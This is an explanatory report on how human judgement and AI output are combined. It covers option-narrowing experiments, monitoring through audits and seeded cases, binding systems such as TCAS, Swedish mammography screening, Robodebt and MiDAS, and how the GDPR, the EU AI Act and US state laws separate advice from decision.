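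The AI gave every burning square a score between 0 and 1. The player could choose only squares whose scores were within a set margin of the best one (apart from a small random adjustment). For example, if the margin was 0.1 and the best score was 1, the player could choose a square scoring 0.92 but not one scoring 0.6. The player's options range from essentially no choice at a margin of 0 to any burning square at a margin of 1.

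At the best margin, around 0.1, players did about 30% better than people without help and 2.3% better than the AI alone, measured by how many squares caught fire. The improvement over the AI was small but statistically significant. Players didn't have to work out when to trust the AI, because the system blocked the moves it rated as bad. They used their own judgement only where the AI rated the options similarly, so choosing differently from the AI was unlikely to do much harm.

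Straitouri and colleagues found the best margin by trial and error. Their algorithm tries values across the whole range, drops the parts that give poor results, and tests the remaining parts more finely. This is practical in a game that people can play 16,000 times with an immediate score. It would be much harder in a hospital, where the result of a treatment may take years to appear and trying a bad margin could harm patients. The researchers tested this system only on the game.

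Narrowing choices gives the AI directive power over the options it removes. If it leaves out the best option, nobody can choose it. In the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4's list of five diagnoses included the correct one in 80% of cases. Radiologists limited to this list could not have scored above 80%. A safer version would let people choose an excluded option if they gave a reason, although this would bring back the problem of deciding when to trust the AI.

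A list of options can influence people even when they are free to ignore it. Medical Economics (2025) reports a trial without AI in which 402 American primary care physicians responded to common clinical situations. They chose an alternative treatment 62% of the time when they saw several alternatives and 44% of the time when they saw only one.

### Overseeing the whole system

No way of combining AI and human judgement on individual cases guarantees that anyone will notice when the AI gets worse. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed to notice than a doctor treating patients under time pressure, because they can monitor results across many patients. They didn't test this, but simple statistical reasoning supports it.

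Suppose a program's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. A doctor who uses it for ten patients should expect two errors instead of one. But even before the fall, she had a 26% chance of seeing two or more errors in ten cases, so she can infer very little from two errors. A hospital that checks 400 cases would expect about 40 errors before the fall and 80 after it. Chance alone would almost never produce such a large increase.

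**Audits of outcomes**, which compare the AI's past answers with what later happened, have the strongest record of finding serious faults. Researchers used them to discover the failures of Epic's sepsis program and the racial bias in software for allocating extra care. A doctor could not have seen that bias in any single patient, because it appeared only in comparisons between groups. However, audits are slow, and they can mislead if some outcomes are missing or treatment has changed them.

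**Drift monitoring** means checking for changes in the AI's inputs and outputs, often before the outcomes are known. If a program normally flags 12% of X-rays and suddenly flags 5%, someone should investigate. The cause might be a fault, a new scanner or a healthier group of patients, so the drop shows only that something has changed. A program can also become less accurate while flagging the same share of X-rays.

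Judging first could be useful here, even though it didn't protect the physicians in the heart-sound trial. Their unaided answers remained about as accurate as before while the AI got worse. Suppose physicians are right 75% of the time alone and their errors are independent of the AI's. They would agree with the AI in 70% of cases when it is 90% accurate, but in only 50% when it is 50% accurate. A hospital that recorded the first answers could detect this drop in agreement across a few hundred cases without knowing the correct diagnoses. It would still have to find out whether the AI or the physicians had got worse.

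**Seeded test cases** are cases with known answers that an organisation mixes into ordinary work to test the AI, the people who check it, or both. If reviewers catch the errors in all 60 seeded cases, the organisation can be about 95% confident that they would miss fewer than 5% of similar errors. The trials with planted errors show that this method can measure how often people accept wrong advice, but not that regular testing makes people more careful. Seeded errors that are easier to spot than real ones would make the reviewers look better than they are.

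**Appeals** let the people affected by a decision challenge it. An applicant may know that her file is out of date or contains someone else's details, which monitoring may not reveal. But appeals find only some kinds of error. Someone wrongly granted a loan has no reason to complain, and a patient whose cancer the program missed doesn't know there is anything to appeal. A low number of appeals is therefore weak evidence that decisions are correct. There seems to be little experimental evidence on how well appeals correct AI errors, but the results on advice suggest that someone other than the original decision-maker should hear the appeal, and should judge the case before seeing what the AI decided.

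## What happens when AI output is binding?

Binding automation has worked well in some settings and done great harm in others. In a Swedish trial, an AI score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, and screening found more cancers with 44% less reading. In Michigan, a computer system accused tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud, and most of the accusations were wrong. The most harmful systems used very simple rules, so how sophisticated the software was explains little of the difference. The outcome depended more on how soon someone noticed the errors and whether the people who had to object were able to.

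### Better routine work, worse failures

Researchers who study automation expect that the more of a task a machine takes over, the better the work will go while the machine is reliable, and the worse it will go when the machine fails and a person has to step in. They call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

Onnasch and colleagues tested the idea in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise and defend in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). Every experiment compared at least two degrees of automation (DOA). The degree was higher when the machine performed more of the four functions in Parasuraman's model, from acquiring information to carrying out an action, or did more of the work within one of them.

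The rank correlation (which runs from −1 to 1) between degree of automation and performance was 0.51 while the machine worked and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand. People with more automation also tended to have a slightly lower workload and a poorer grasp of what was going on.

Six of the experiments compared a machine that only gathered or analysed information with one that also selected an action. In those six, the correlations were 0.68 and −0.90. A person who chooses the action has to keep following the situation, which may be why she copes better when the machine stops. But the −0.90 is weak evidence, because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown. Even a program that only recommends a CT scan has selected an action, so advice may also leave people somewhat less able to cope when the machine stops.

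Later studies conflict on whether the effect occurs in real jobs. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for it among professional operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. With more automation, the operators did no worse after a failure, and one measure of their awareness improved.

Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment didn't test a failure of the automation it varied. That automation guided operators through procedures, and it kept working when the fault occurred, which was a valve that didn't close. The operators' own ratings also fitted the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues still accept that the evidence from complex settings is ambiguous. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) adds that the classic results come from trained operators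 in bounded domains, whereas generative AI performs all four functions for people with no training.

The meta-analysis also covers only failures in which the machine stops and the operator has to take over. It does not cover cases like a benefits system that wrongly accuses someone but keeps running and looks normal.

### Collision avoidance in the air

Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), whose instructions pilots must obey. TCAS sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. It uses the replies to calculate each aircraft's distance, bearing and closing speed, and then the time until that aircraft and the airliner are closest. Two airliners that are 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 40 seconds.

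The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an accident study by the US aviation regulator, describes how the collision avoidance system TCAS warns pilots. Above 20,000 feet, TCAS announces "traffic" 48 seconds before the aircraft are due to be closest. The pilots should look for the other aircraft but not yet manoeuvre. If the aircraft are still on course to pass too close at 35 seconds, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, usually an instruction to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. The two aircraft's computers coordinate by radio so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. TCAS keeps recalculating and can call for a steeper manoeuvre or reverse its direction.

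A resolution advisory from an aircraft's collision avoidance system (TCAS) is directive, despite its name. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires pilots to follow the advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. According to the guidance *ACAS*, controllers must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". The same guidance notes that TCAS has more accurate altitude data than a controller's radar and reassesses the manoeuvre every second.

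Another reason for crews to obey is that the instructions to the two aircraft are coordinated. If both crews react within five seconds, each aircraft moves about 700 feet in the time that remains, which puts about 1,400 feet between them. If one crew goes the wrong way at the same rate, the gap hardly changes.

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board and a DHL cargo Boeing with two pilots were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich, who was working alone at two screens, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the planes' automatic collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

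The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb, and the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction and said the other aircraft was at two o'clock, to the right, when it was approaching from the left. Both aircraft descended and collided 36 seconds after the advisories, killing all 71 people on board.

Germany's accident investigation agency, the BFU, blamed both the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending. Its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) also found that the rules for TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual ranked the controller above TCAS, while the Boeing's manual required its crew to obey TCAS, so each crew was following its own rules. The planes would very probably have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS,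 and might have if neither had, because the Boeing could have stayed level while the Tupolev passed beneath it. An instruction that depends on coordination can therefore be worse than no instruction if only one side is required to follow it.

The rule is now clear, but pilots often fail to comply. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examines 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, using a year of European radar data. Eight seconds after the advisory, 38% of aircraft were flying at the required vertical rate by the stricter of two scoring methods, and 55% by the other. The stricter method classed 34% as flying in the opposite direction, compared with 1% under the other, according to the summary *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*.

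The methods differ because aircraft take time to change direction. A pilot may take five seconds to react and then needs another 3.1 seconds to go from level flight to 1,500 feet per minute at the expected acceleration, so she misses the eight-second mark even though she has done everything correctly. If she was climbing when TCAS issued a descend command, the stricter method can count her as disobeying while she is still slowing the climb. At 12 seconds the two methods give nearly the same result, 55% and 54%.

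Almost half of crews therefore did not fly the advisory correctly even then, although some of them responded too weakly or too strongly rather than ignoring it. Aircraft passed each other with more vertical distance when their crews complied. The study didn't examine why the other crews failed to comply. Airbus offers a function that connects TCAS to the autopilot, which can then fly the manoeuvre by default, so the pilot can take over but no longer has to carry out the order herself.

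TCAS doesn't learn from data. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, 2010) describes its logic as hand-crafted over many years, with numerous adjustable parameters and rules of thumb. Holland explains that its successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a table of actions that a computer has optimised in advance. *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, from the United Nations aviation agency (ICAO), reports that in simulations ACAS X reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by about 20% and raised fewer unnecessary alerts.

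The case for obeying TCAS also applies to a learned system when people have no time to deliberate and must coordinate their actions, but TCAS's safety record doesn't show that a learned system would be safe. TCAS has fixed logic and takes only a few numbers as input, such as distance and altitude, so engineers can test it on a huge number of simulated encounters before anyone has to obey it. Nobody can simulate the full range of X-rays or patient records that a learned medical system might receive.

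### Breast screening in Sweden

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to a system in which AI determined the number of readers. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. This is a form of deferral in which a person reads every examination, whatever the AI's score. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

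The AI had authority only over the second reading. It could not clear a woman by itself, because at least one radiologist read every examination and could call her back for further tests.

Earlier analyses had established the rise in detection and the lighter workload. The final analysis measured interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a mammogram that seemed normal. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with standard reading. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

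ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the interval cancer result as a 12% reduction. The confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had designed the trial to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did so narrowly. This is good evidence that removing most second readings was safe, and weak evidence that it prevented interval cancers.

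The rise in sensitivity should also be interpreted cautiously. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers (338 compared with 262) but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93), so most of the extra cancers probably would not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes the optimistic view, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The trial also can't separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the marks on the images.

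Many Swedish regions have started using AI in this way, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. They will have to watch for changes in the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested two versions on Norwegian mammograms. The version from the Swedish trial gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and a newer one gave it to 93.5%. That seems to be an improvement, but an update can change who gets a second reader even if the rule stays the same.

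### Diagnosing diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, often without early symptoms. An AI system called IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, diagnoses this damage in primary care clinics. A staff member photographs both eyes, and the system either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year, without a specialist looking at the photographs first. The patient's doctor can still refer someone the AI has cleared, but has little reason to unless the patient has symptoms.

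Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) reported the main test in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They recruited 900 people with diabetes at ten American clinics and compared the AI's results with the judgement of an independent centre that had more detailed images. Sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, both above targets set in advance. The US regulator authorised the system that year.

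About 24% of the participants had disease that needed referral. Among 1,000 patients with the same rate of disease, the AI would correctly refer about 209, refer 71 unnecessarily and miss 31. A missed patient who returns in a year can be screened again, so the error is less dangerous than a missed emergency, but she may take the result as a reason not to come back.

Later evidence suggests that the greatest benefit is convenience. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI examination at their diabetes clinic or a referral for an eye appointment. Everyone in the AI group completed the examination, compared with 22% of the referral group. Of the 25 people with an abnormal AI result, 16 later saw an eye specialist.

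Most patients in the comparison group had no examination within six months, so even a less accurate test would have found disease that ordinary care missed. The trial doesn't show that the AI's output needed to be binding. A specialist who read the same photographs remotely might have achieved much of the gain, although patients would have had to wait for the result.

### Prescriptions in Utah

Under one programme, Utah lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications. A doctor has already chosen the drug and the patient has already taken it, so the AI decides only whether the drug is still suitable.

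A pilot that began on 5 October 2026 lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne. Becker's Hospital Review describes its design in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, and physicians reduce their review in stages:

| Patients | What physicians do | The AI's role |
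|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approve each prescription before it takes effect | Advisory |
| Up to the 500th | Review each decision afterwards | Directive |
| After that | Check a weekly sample | Directive |

If physicians find no serious errors among the first 100 patients, Utah can be about 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below 3%. After 500 patients without one, that limit falls to 0.6%. Weekly samples are much weaker at detecting a new problem. If a sample contained 20 prescriptions and 1% of all prescriptions had a serious error, physicians would have only an 18% chance of seeing one that week.

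These calculations assume that physicians notice the AI's errors when they review its answers, which the experiments on advice give reason to doubt. Utah would get better evidence if physicians chose a treatment for some patients without seeing the AI's answer. The pilot also needs results from patients, which will take longer because acne treatments typically need weeks to work.

### Robodebt

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, from 2015 to 2019, the government compared the income that people had reported while receiving benefits with their income in tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave only a total for the year or for a period of employment. The system did little more than divide that total by the number of fortnights, as if people had earned the same amount in each one.

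Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. She correctly reported no income during her claim. The system divided her A$26,000 by the year's 26 fortnights and treated her as having earned A$1,000 in each one, including those when she was unemployed. It then calculated that the government had overpaid her.

Such a mismatch had previously been a reason for staff to investigate, and staff could ask employers for payslips. They handled about 20,000 cases a year. The automated scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week and left recipients to find the evidence, sometimes for jobs they had held years earlier. If they didn't reply or couldn't find the records, the scheme used the average to calculate a debt. The government could then take money from their benefits or tax refunds, or pass the debt to a collection agency.

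Debts based only on averaging had no legal basis, even if the person did owe money. According to a 2021 Federal Court judgment, the government claimed a total of A$1.76 billion in such debts from about 433,000 people. It had collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

The scheme lasted for years after officials had reason to know about the problem. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging was not a lawful way to establish such debts. Tribunal members later overturned individual debts for the same reason. Those rulings didn't bind the government in other cases, and it neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The government had also counted the expected savings in its budget, so ending the scheme would have left a shortfall.

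A test case stopped Australia's Robodebt scheme. Victoria Legal Aid helped Deanna Amato challenge her debt in the Federal Court, and in November 2019 the government conceded that the debt was invalid. The government stopped using income averages alone as proof of debt, and in 2020 it announced refunds.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake and also accused claimants of fraud. Its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which began operating in October 2013, checked claimants' statements against employers' records for discrepancies. It sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter, as Robodebt did over a year.

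When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire and allowed ten days for a reply. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer used because they had stopped claiming. MiDAS treated a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud. The penalty could be four times the alleged overpayment, so a disputed $2,000 could become a demand for $10,000 before interest. The state collected the money from wages and tax refunds, and some people learned of the accusation only after the state had taken their money.

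The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from this period:

| How the agency found fraud | Cases | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Findings with staff involvement had about half the error rate of those without it, but the agency didn't assign cases at random, so staff may have received easier ones. Even with their involvement, nearly half the findings were wrong. Staff who begin with a computer-generated accusation and no reply from the accused may have little reason to reject it.

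People had a right to appeal, but someone who never saw the notice could easily miss the deadline. The penalties also brought in money, which made the system look successful. Fully automated findings ended in 2015, after claimants and their lawyers challenged the system in court and the federal government began asking questions, but refunds took years longer.

Robodebt and MiDAS did this damage without machine learning. A caseworker with the same records would have had a reason to ask questions. Both agencies instead let the software turn weak evidence into a debt if nobody answered, so the failure was in the authority they gave it. A more accurate program would have harmed fewer people, but the agencies would still have treated an unopened letter as evidence of guilt.

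### Why the outcomes differed

| System | Time available | When errors usually come to light | Who can stop or correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Seconds | Within a minute | The pilot |
| Swedish breast screening | Days | Up to two years later | The radiologist, for a woman given one reader |
| Diabetic eye diagnosis | Weeks | At the next examination, or when symptoms appear | The patient's doctor |
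| Acne prescriptions | Days | Weeks later | The physician at review, or the patient |
| Robodebt | Months | Often only after a challenge | The person accused |
| MiDAS | Months | Often only after a challenge | The person accused |

Of these systems, only TCAS has to be binding because of speed. The others save labour or shorten a wait, and an organisation could require a person's approval in each of them if it accepted the extra work or delay. Binding output was least justified in Robodebt and MiDAS, because the alleged overpayments were often months or years old and another week of checking would have done no harm.

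A narrow task makes a system easier to test, but a task can look narrower than it is. IDx-DR screens people with diabetes for one disease and can reject photographs too poor to use. Robodebt's calculation was even narrower, but it failed because people's working lives varied more than the formula allowed for, and it had no way to detect cases the formula didn't fit.

Slow feedback was manageable where someone actively looked for errors. The Swedish researchers followed every woman for two years, including those the AI had sent to a single reader. The two benefits agencies relied mainly on complaints to find errors. If someone paid a false debt because she couldn't find her payslips, her payment was recorded as a successful recovery.

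Whether an error can be reversed only partly determines whether AI output should be binding. A mid-air collision is irreversible, yet pilots must follow instructions from TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, because hesitating is more dangerous. A wrongly assessed debt can be refunded, but a refund years later doesn't restore a lost home or undo the distress. An agency can make such errors much easier to reverse by waiting to collect until it has heard from the person or an independent reviewer has confirmed the debt.

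Liability also affects how soon an organisation corrects its errors. The developer of IDx-DR says it accepts liability for the system's diagnostic errors, which gives it a financial reason to find them. While a pilot follows an advisory, she remains responsible for her aircraft, but the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from others. In the benefits cases, the people accused bore the cost first and had to sue to recover it. Michigan agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2022, seven years after it stopped the automated findings.

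## Where does the law draw the line between advice and decision?

AI output can legally count as a decision even when a person formally makes the choice. The European Union's highest court ruled in 2023 that a credit score was an automated decision because banks nearly always followed it. The EU's AI Act covers software that only influences who gets a job, while California's privacy rules stop applying if a competent person properly reviews the output. Critics argue that such laws rely too heavily on human reviewers, who often miss the errors that lawmakers expect them to catch.

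Some legal rules apply only if no person took a meaningful part in the decision. Others apply if the AI influenced the result enough. An employer may be able to avoid the first kind by adding a human reviewer, but that works much less well against the second, because the AI may influence the reviewer too.

### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contains the best-known test of human involvement. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation can still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract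 or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidance that a decision still counts as "solely" automated if an employee just clicks "confirm" after every result. The review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

The rule is harder to apply when one organisation produces the output and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and supplies this score to banks. A lender turned down a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets.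 It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's highest court held that calculating the score could itself be an automated decision. Article 22 has three conditions, and the court found that the score met all of them:

1. **There must be a decision.** The GDPR doesn't define the word. The court read it broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, partly because the law's introductory notes extend it to any "measure" that significantly affects someone.
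2. **The decision must rest solely on automated processing.** Everyone accepted that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.
3. **It must have legal or similarly significant effects.** The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The CJEU also had a practical reason for refusing to treat the score as a mere preparatory act. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA wouldn't owe OQ this information, and the bank couldn't provide it because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Scoring of this kind is now prohibited unless an exception applies, even if nobody objects.

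The court looked at who had effective authority over the loan decision and found that SCHUFA had much of it. If the line depended on who must act, SCHUFA would only be giving advice, because the customer gets her loan unless the bank refuses it.

The ruling is less clear about how much influence makes a score a decision. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, points out that the result depended on a factual finding about how banks used the score. Suppose 200 of a bank's applicants have insufficient scores. If the bank refuses 196 of them, the score is very probably a decision. If it refuses 120, the answer is unclear, because the judgment sets no threshold. Even 196 refusals wouldn't prove that the score caused them, because the bank might have turned down the same people over their incomes. Researchers can measure an adviser's influence by varying its advice at random, but a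 credit agency can hardly give borrowers random scores.

The court strengthened the right to an explanation in a February 2025 case about the Austrian branch of the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. It held that a person must be able to understand which of her data the system used and how, so giving her a complex formula isn't enough.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR from a right not to be subject to automated decisions to a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. The proposal would also make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. The AI Act changes that the EU adopted in July 2026 are separate and left Article 22 as it was.

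The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened this rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally permits automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, including human review and a way to contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. An organisation assessing this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

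Employers seem to find that test hard to apply. After engaging with more than 30 of them, the UK's data protection regulator concluded in March 2026 that most organisations didn't realise they were making solely automated decisions. They therefore lacked the required safeguards.

### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates systems mainly by their intended use. It classes a system as high-risk if the system is, or is a safety component of, certain regulated products that need an outside safety assessment, including many medical devices. An annex also lists sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. A system with a listed use can be high-risk whether it recommends or decides.

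There is an exemption for systems that don't matter much to the result. The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives the wording: a listed system isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The provider, usually the developer, has to show that the system does at least one of the following:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
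- It improves the result of something a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The exemption is never available if the system profiles people.

The law firm Freshfields lists converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. Software that copies dates and job titles from CVs into a standard form would probably qualify, but software that rates candidates would not, because rating people's likely performance at work is profiling.

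Preparatory work can still determine a result without any profiling. Suppose the form has no field for career breaks, so a candidate who spent three years caring for a parent appears to have been unemployed. The recruiter then decides without seeing a fact that might have changed the decision. In Anthropic's trial with professional analysts, early choices about measures and methods likewise predicted most of the final recommendations. Whether a preparatory task is harmless depends on what it leaves out and whether anyone looks at the original.

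In draft guidelines from May 2026, the Commission said that companies can't exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", which some had hoped would be enough (quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system*, 2026). Human involvement may help to show that a task is preparatory, but it doesn't change the system's purpose. Angene (2026) likewise concludes in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool that materially influences an employment decision may be high-risk even if a person makes the final choice.

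McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that software is likely to be high-risk if it materially influences someone's career, livelihood or rights, and unlikely to be if its function is purely logistical, informational or retrospective. This is useful for sorting obvious cases, but relying on the label "informational" is risky because information can itself materially influence a decision.

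According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider can't use a disclaimer in its terms of service to exclude high-risk uses that its marketing promotes. A company that advertises a general assistant by showing it ranking job applicants would be selling a hiring tool. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's court can give an authoritative interpretation of the AI Act.

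A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The July 2026 amendments reduced the information required but kept the duty to register, so regulators and the public can still see which companies have classified their systems as not high-risk.

### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and divides the work between two parties. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for decisions that people make. The Act therefore treats advice as a possible risk even when nobody is obliged to follow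 it.

Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, must choose overseers who have competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, and employers must tell workers before using one on them.

The duty to enable awareness is a weak remedy for automation bias. Physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still scored lower when researchers planted errors in its advice. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law's focus on providers, because people's tendency to over-rely on AI also depends on the system's design and the context of its use. A provider can display a warning on the screen, but it can't stop a hospital from giving a radiologist 360 images to check in six hours. The paper also says the duty is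 hard to enforce. An inspector can confirm that a warning exists much more easily than that an overseer had it in mind.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Two checks should catch more errors than one, although both people know what the system concluded, which may lead them to make the same mistake. If lawmakers consider the requirement disproportionate, EU or national law can waive it in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do a great deal of harm.

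Most of this isn't yet in force. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

The Act also exempts systems already on the market on those dates until their design changes significantly. An employer could therefore keep using a hiring tool from 2026 for years without the new oversight duties, as long as the developer made no significant changes to its design. Public authorities and their suppliers, however, must comply by 2 August 2030, whatever the age of the system.

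### Dismissals that a person must decide

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 protects people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, or to end her contract. The GDPR would allow a company to automate these decisions with the worker's explicit consent, but the directive has no such exception. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law.

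Unlike most oversight rules, the directive also addresses the risk that an employee will be afraid to contradict the company's software. A platform must give the people who oversee its automated systems the authority to override a decision, and may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. A worker can ask for a review, and the platform must answer in writing within two weeks.

None of this guarantees that the person who signs a dismissal has thought about it. Cigna's doctors also made their decisions personally, but they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A written explanation at least gives the worker something to challenge, and a reviewer who has to write one needs a reason beyond the software's score.

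### "Substantial factor" and "replaces human decisionmaking"

American states have tried both broad and narrow tests. Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, uses a broad one. It covers a system that makes a "consequential decision", such as one about a job or a loan, or is a "substantial factor" in making it. A factor is substantial if an AI system generates it, it assists in making the decision and it can alter the outcome. Under that wording, advice counts even if the person would have reached the same conclusion without it. Lawmakers later moved the start of the act from February to June 2026 to give themselves time to revise it, so the 2024 wording may no longer describe what employers in Colorado must do.

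California's privacy regulator chose a narrower test. Its rules on automated decision-making technology, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027, cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in significant decisions, including hiring. An earlier draft would also have covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, but the regulator dropped this. A business stays outside the final rules if a person does three things:

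- She knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
- She analyses the output together with any other relevant information.
- She has the authority to make or change the decision.

These conditions are more precise than "meaningful involvement", and a business can train and assign staff to meet them. But they describe what the reviewer knows, does and is allowed to do, not whether she catches errors.

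California's civil rights rules for employers, in force since October 2025, are broader than its privacy rules because they apply to systems that facilitate a decision as well as those that make one. If a recruiter properly reviews a tool's scores, the tool can fall outside the privacy rules, but the employer is still liable if those scores lead her to discriminate.

### One hiring tool under five tests

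Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications for 20 jobs and buys a tool that scores each candidate from 0 to 100. The employer could tell the recruiter to open only the 100 highest-scoring applications, or to read all 1,000 with the score beside each one. It could also switch off the scores and use the tool only to copy details from CVs into a standard form.

| Test | She opens the top 100 | She reads all 1,000 with scores | The tool only fills in forms |
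|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Probably covers the 900 unread applications | Depends on how strongly she draws on the scores | Not covered |
| UK: meaningful human involvement | Probably covers the 900 unread applications | Depends on what her review involves | Not covered |
| EU: AI Act | High-risk | High-risk | Probably exempt |
| Colorado: 2024 wording | Covered | Covered | Probably exempt |
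| California: privacy rules | Covers the 900 unread applications | Not covered if she meets the three conditions | Not covered |

The results differ most when the recruiter reads everything. The AI Act and the Colorado wording still apply because the scores can influence her. The other three tests depend on how she works, which depends largely on how much time she has. If the employer allows 20 hours, she has 72 seconds for each application. She might analyse a short one properly in that time, but she'd be under pressure to skim the low-scoring applications and look for reasons to agree with the scores.

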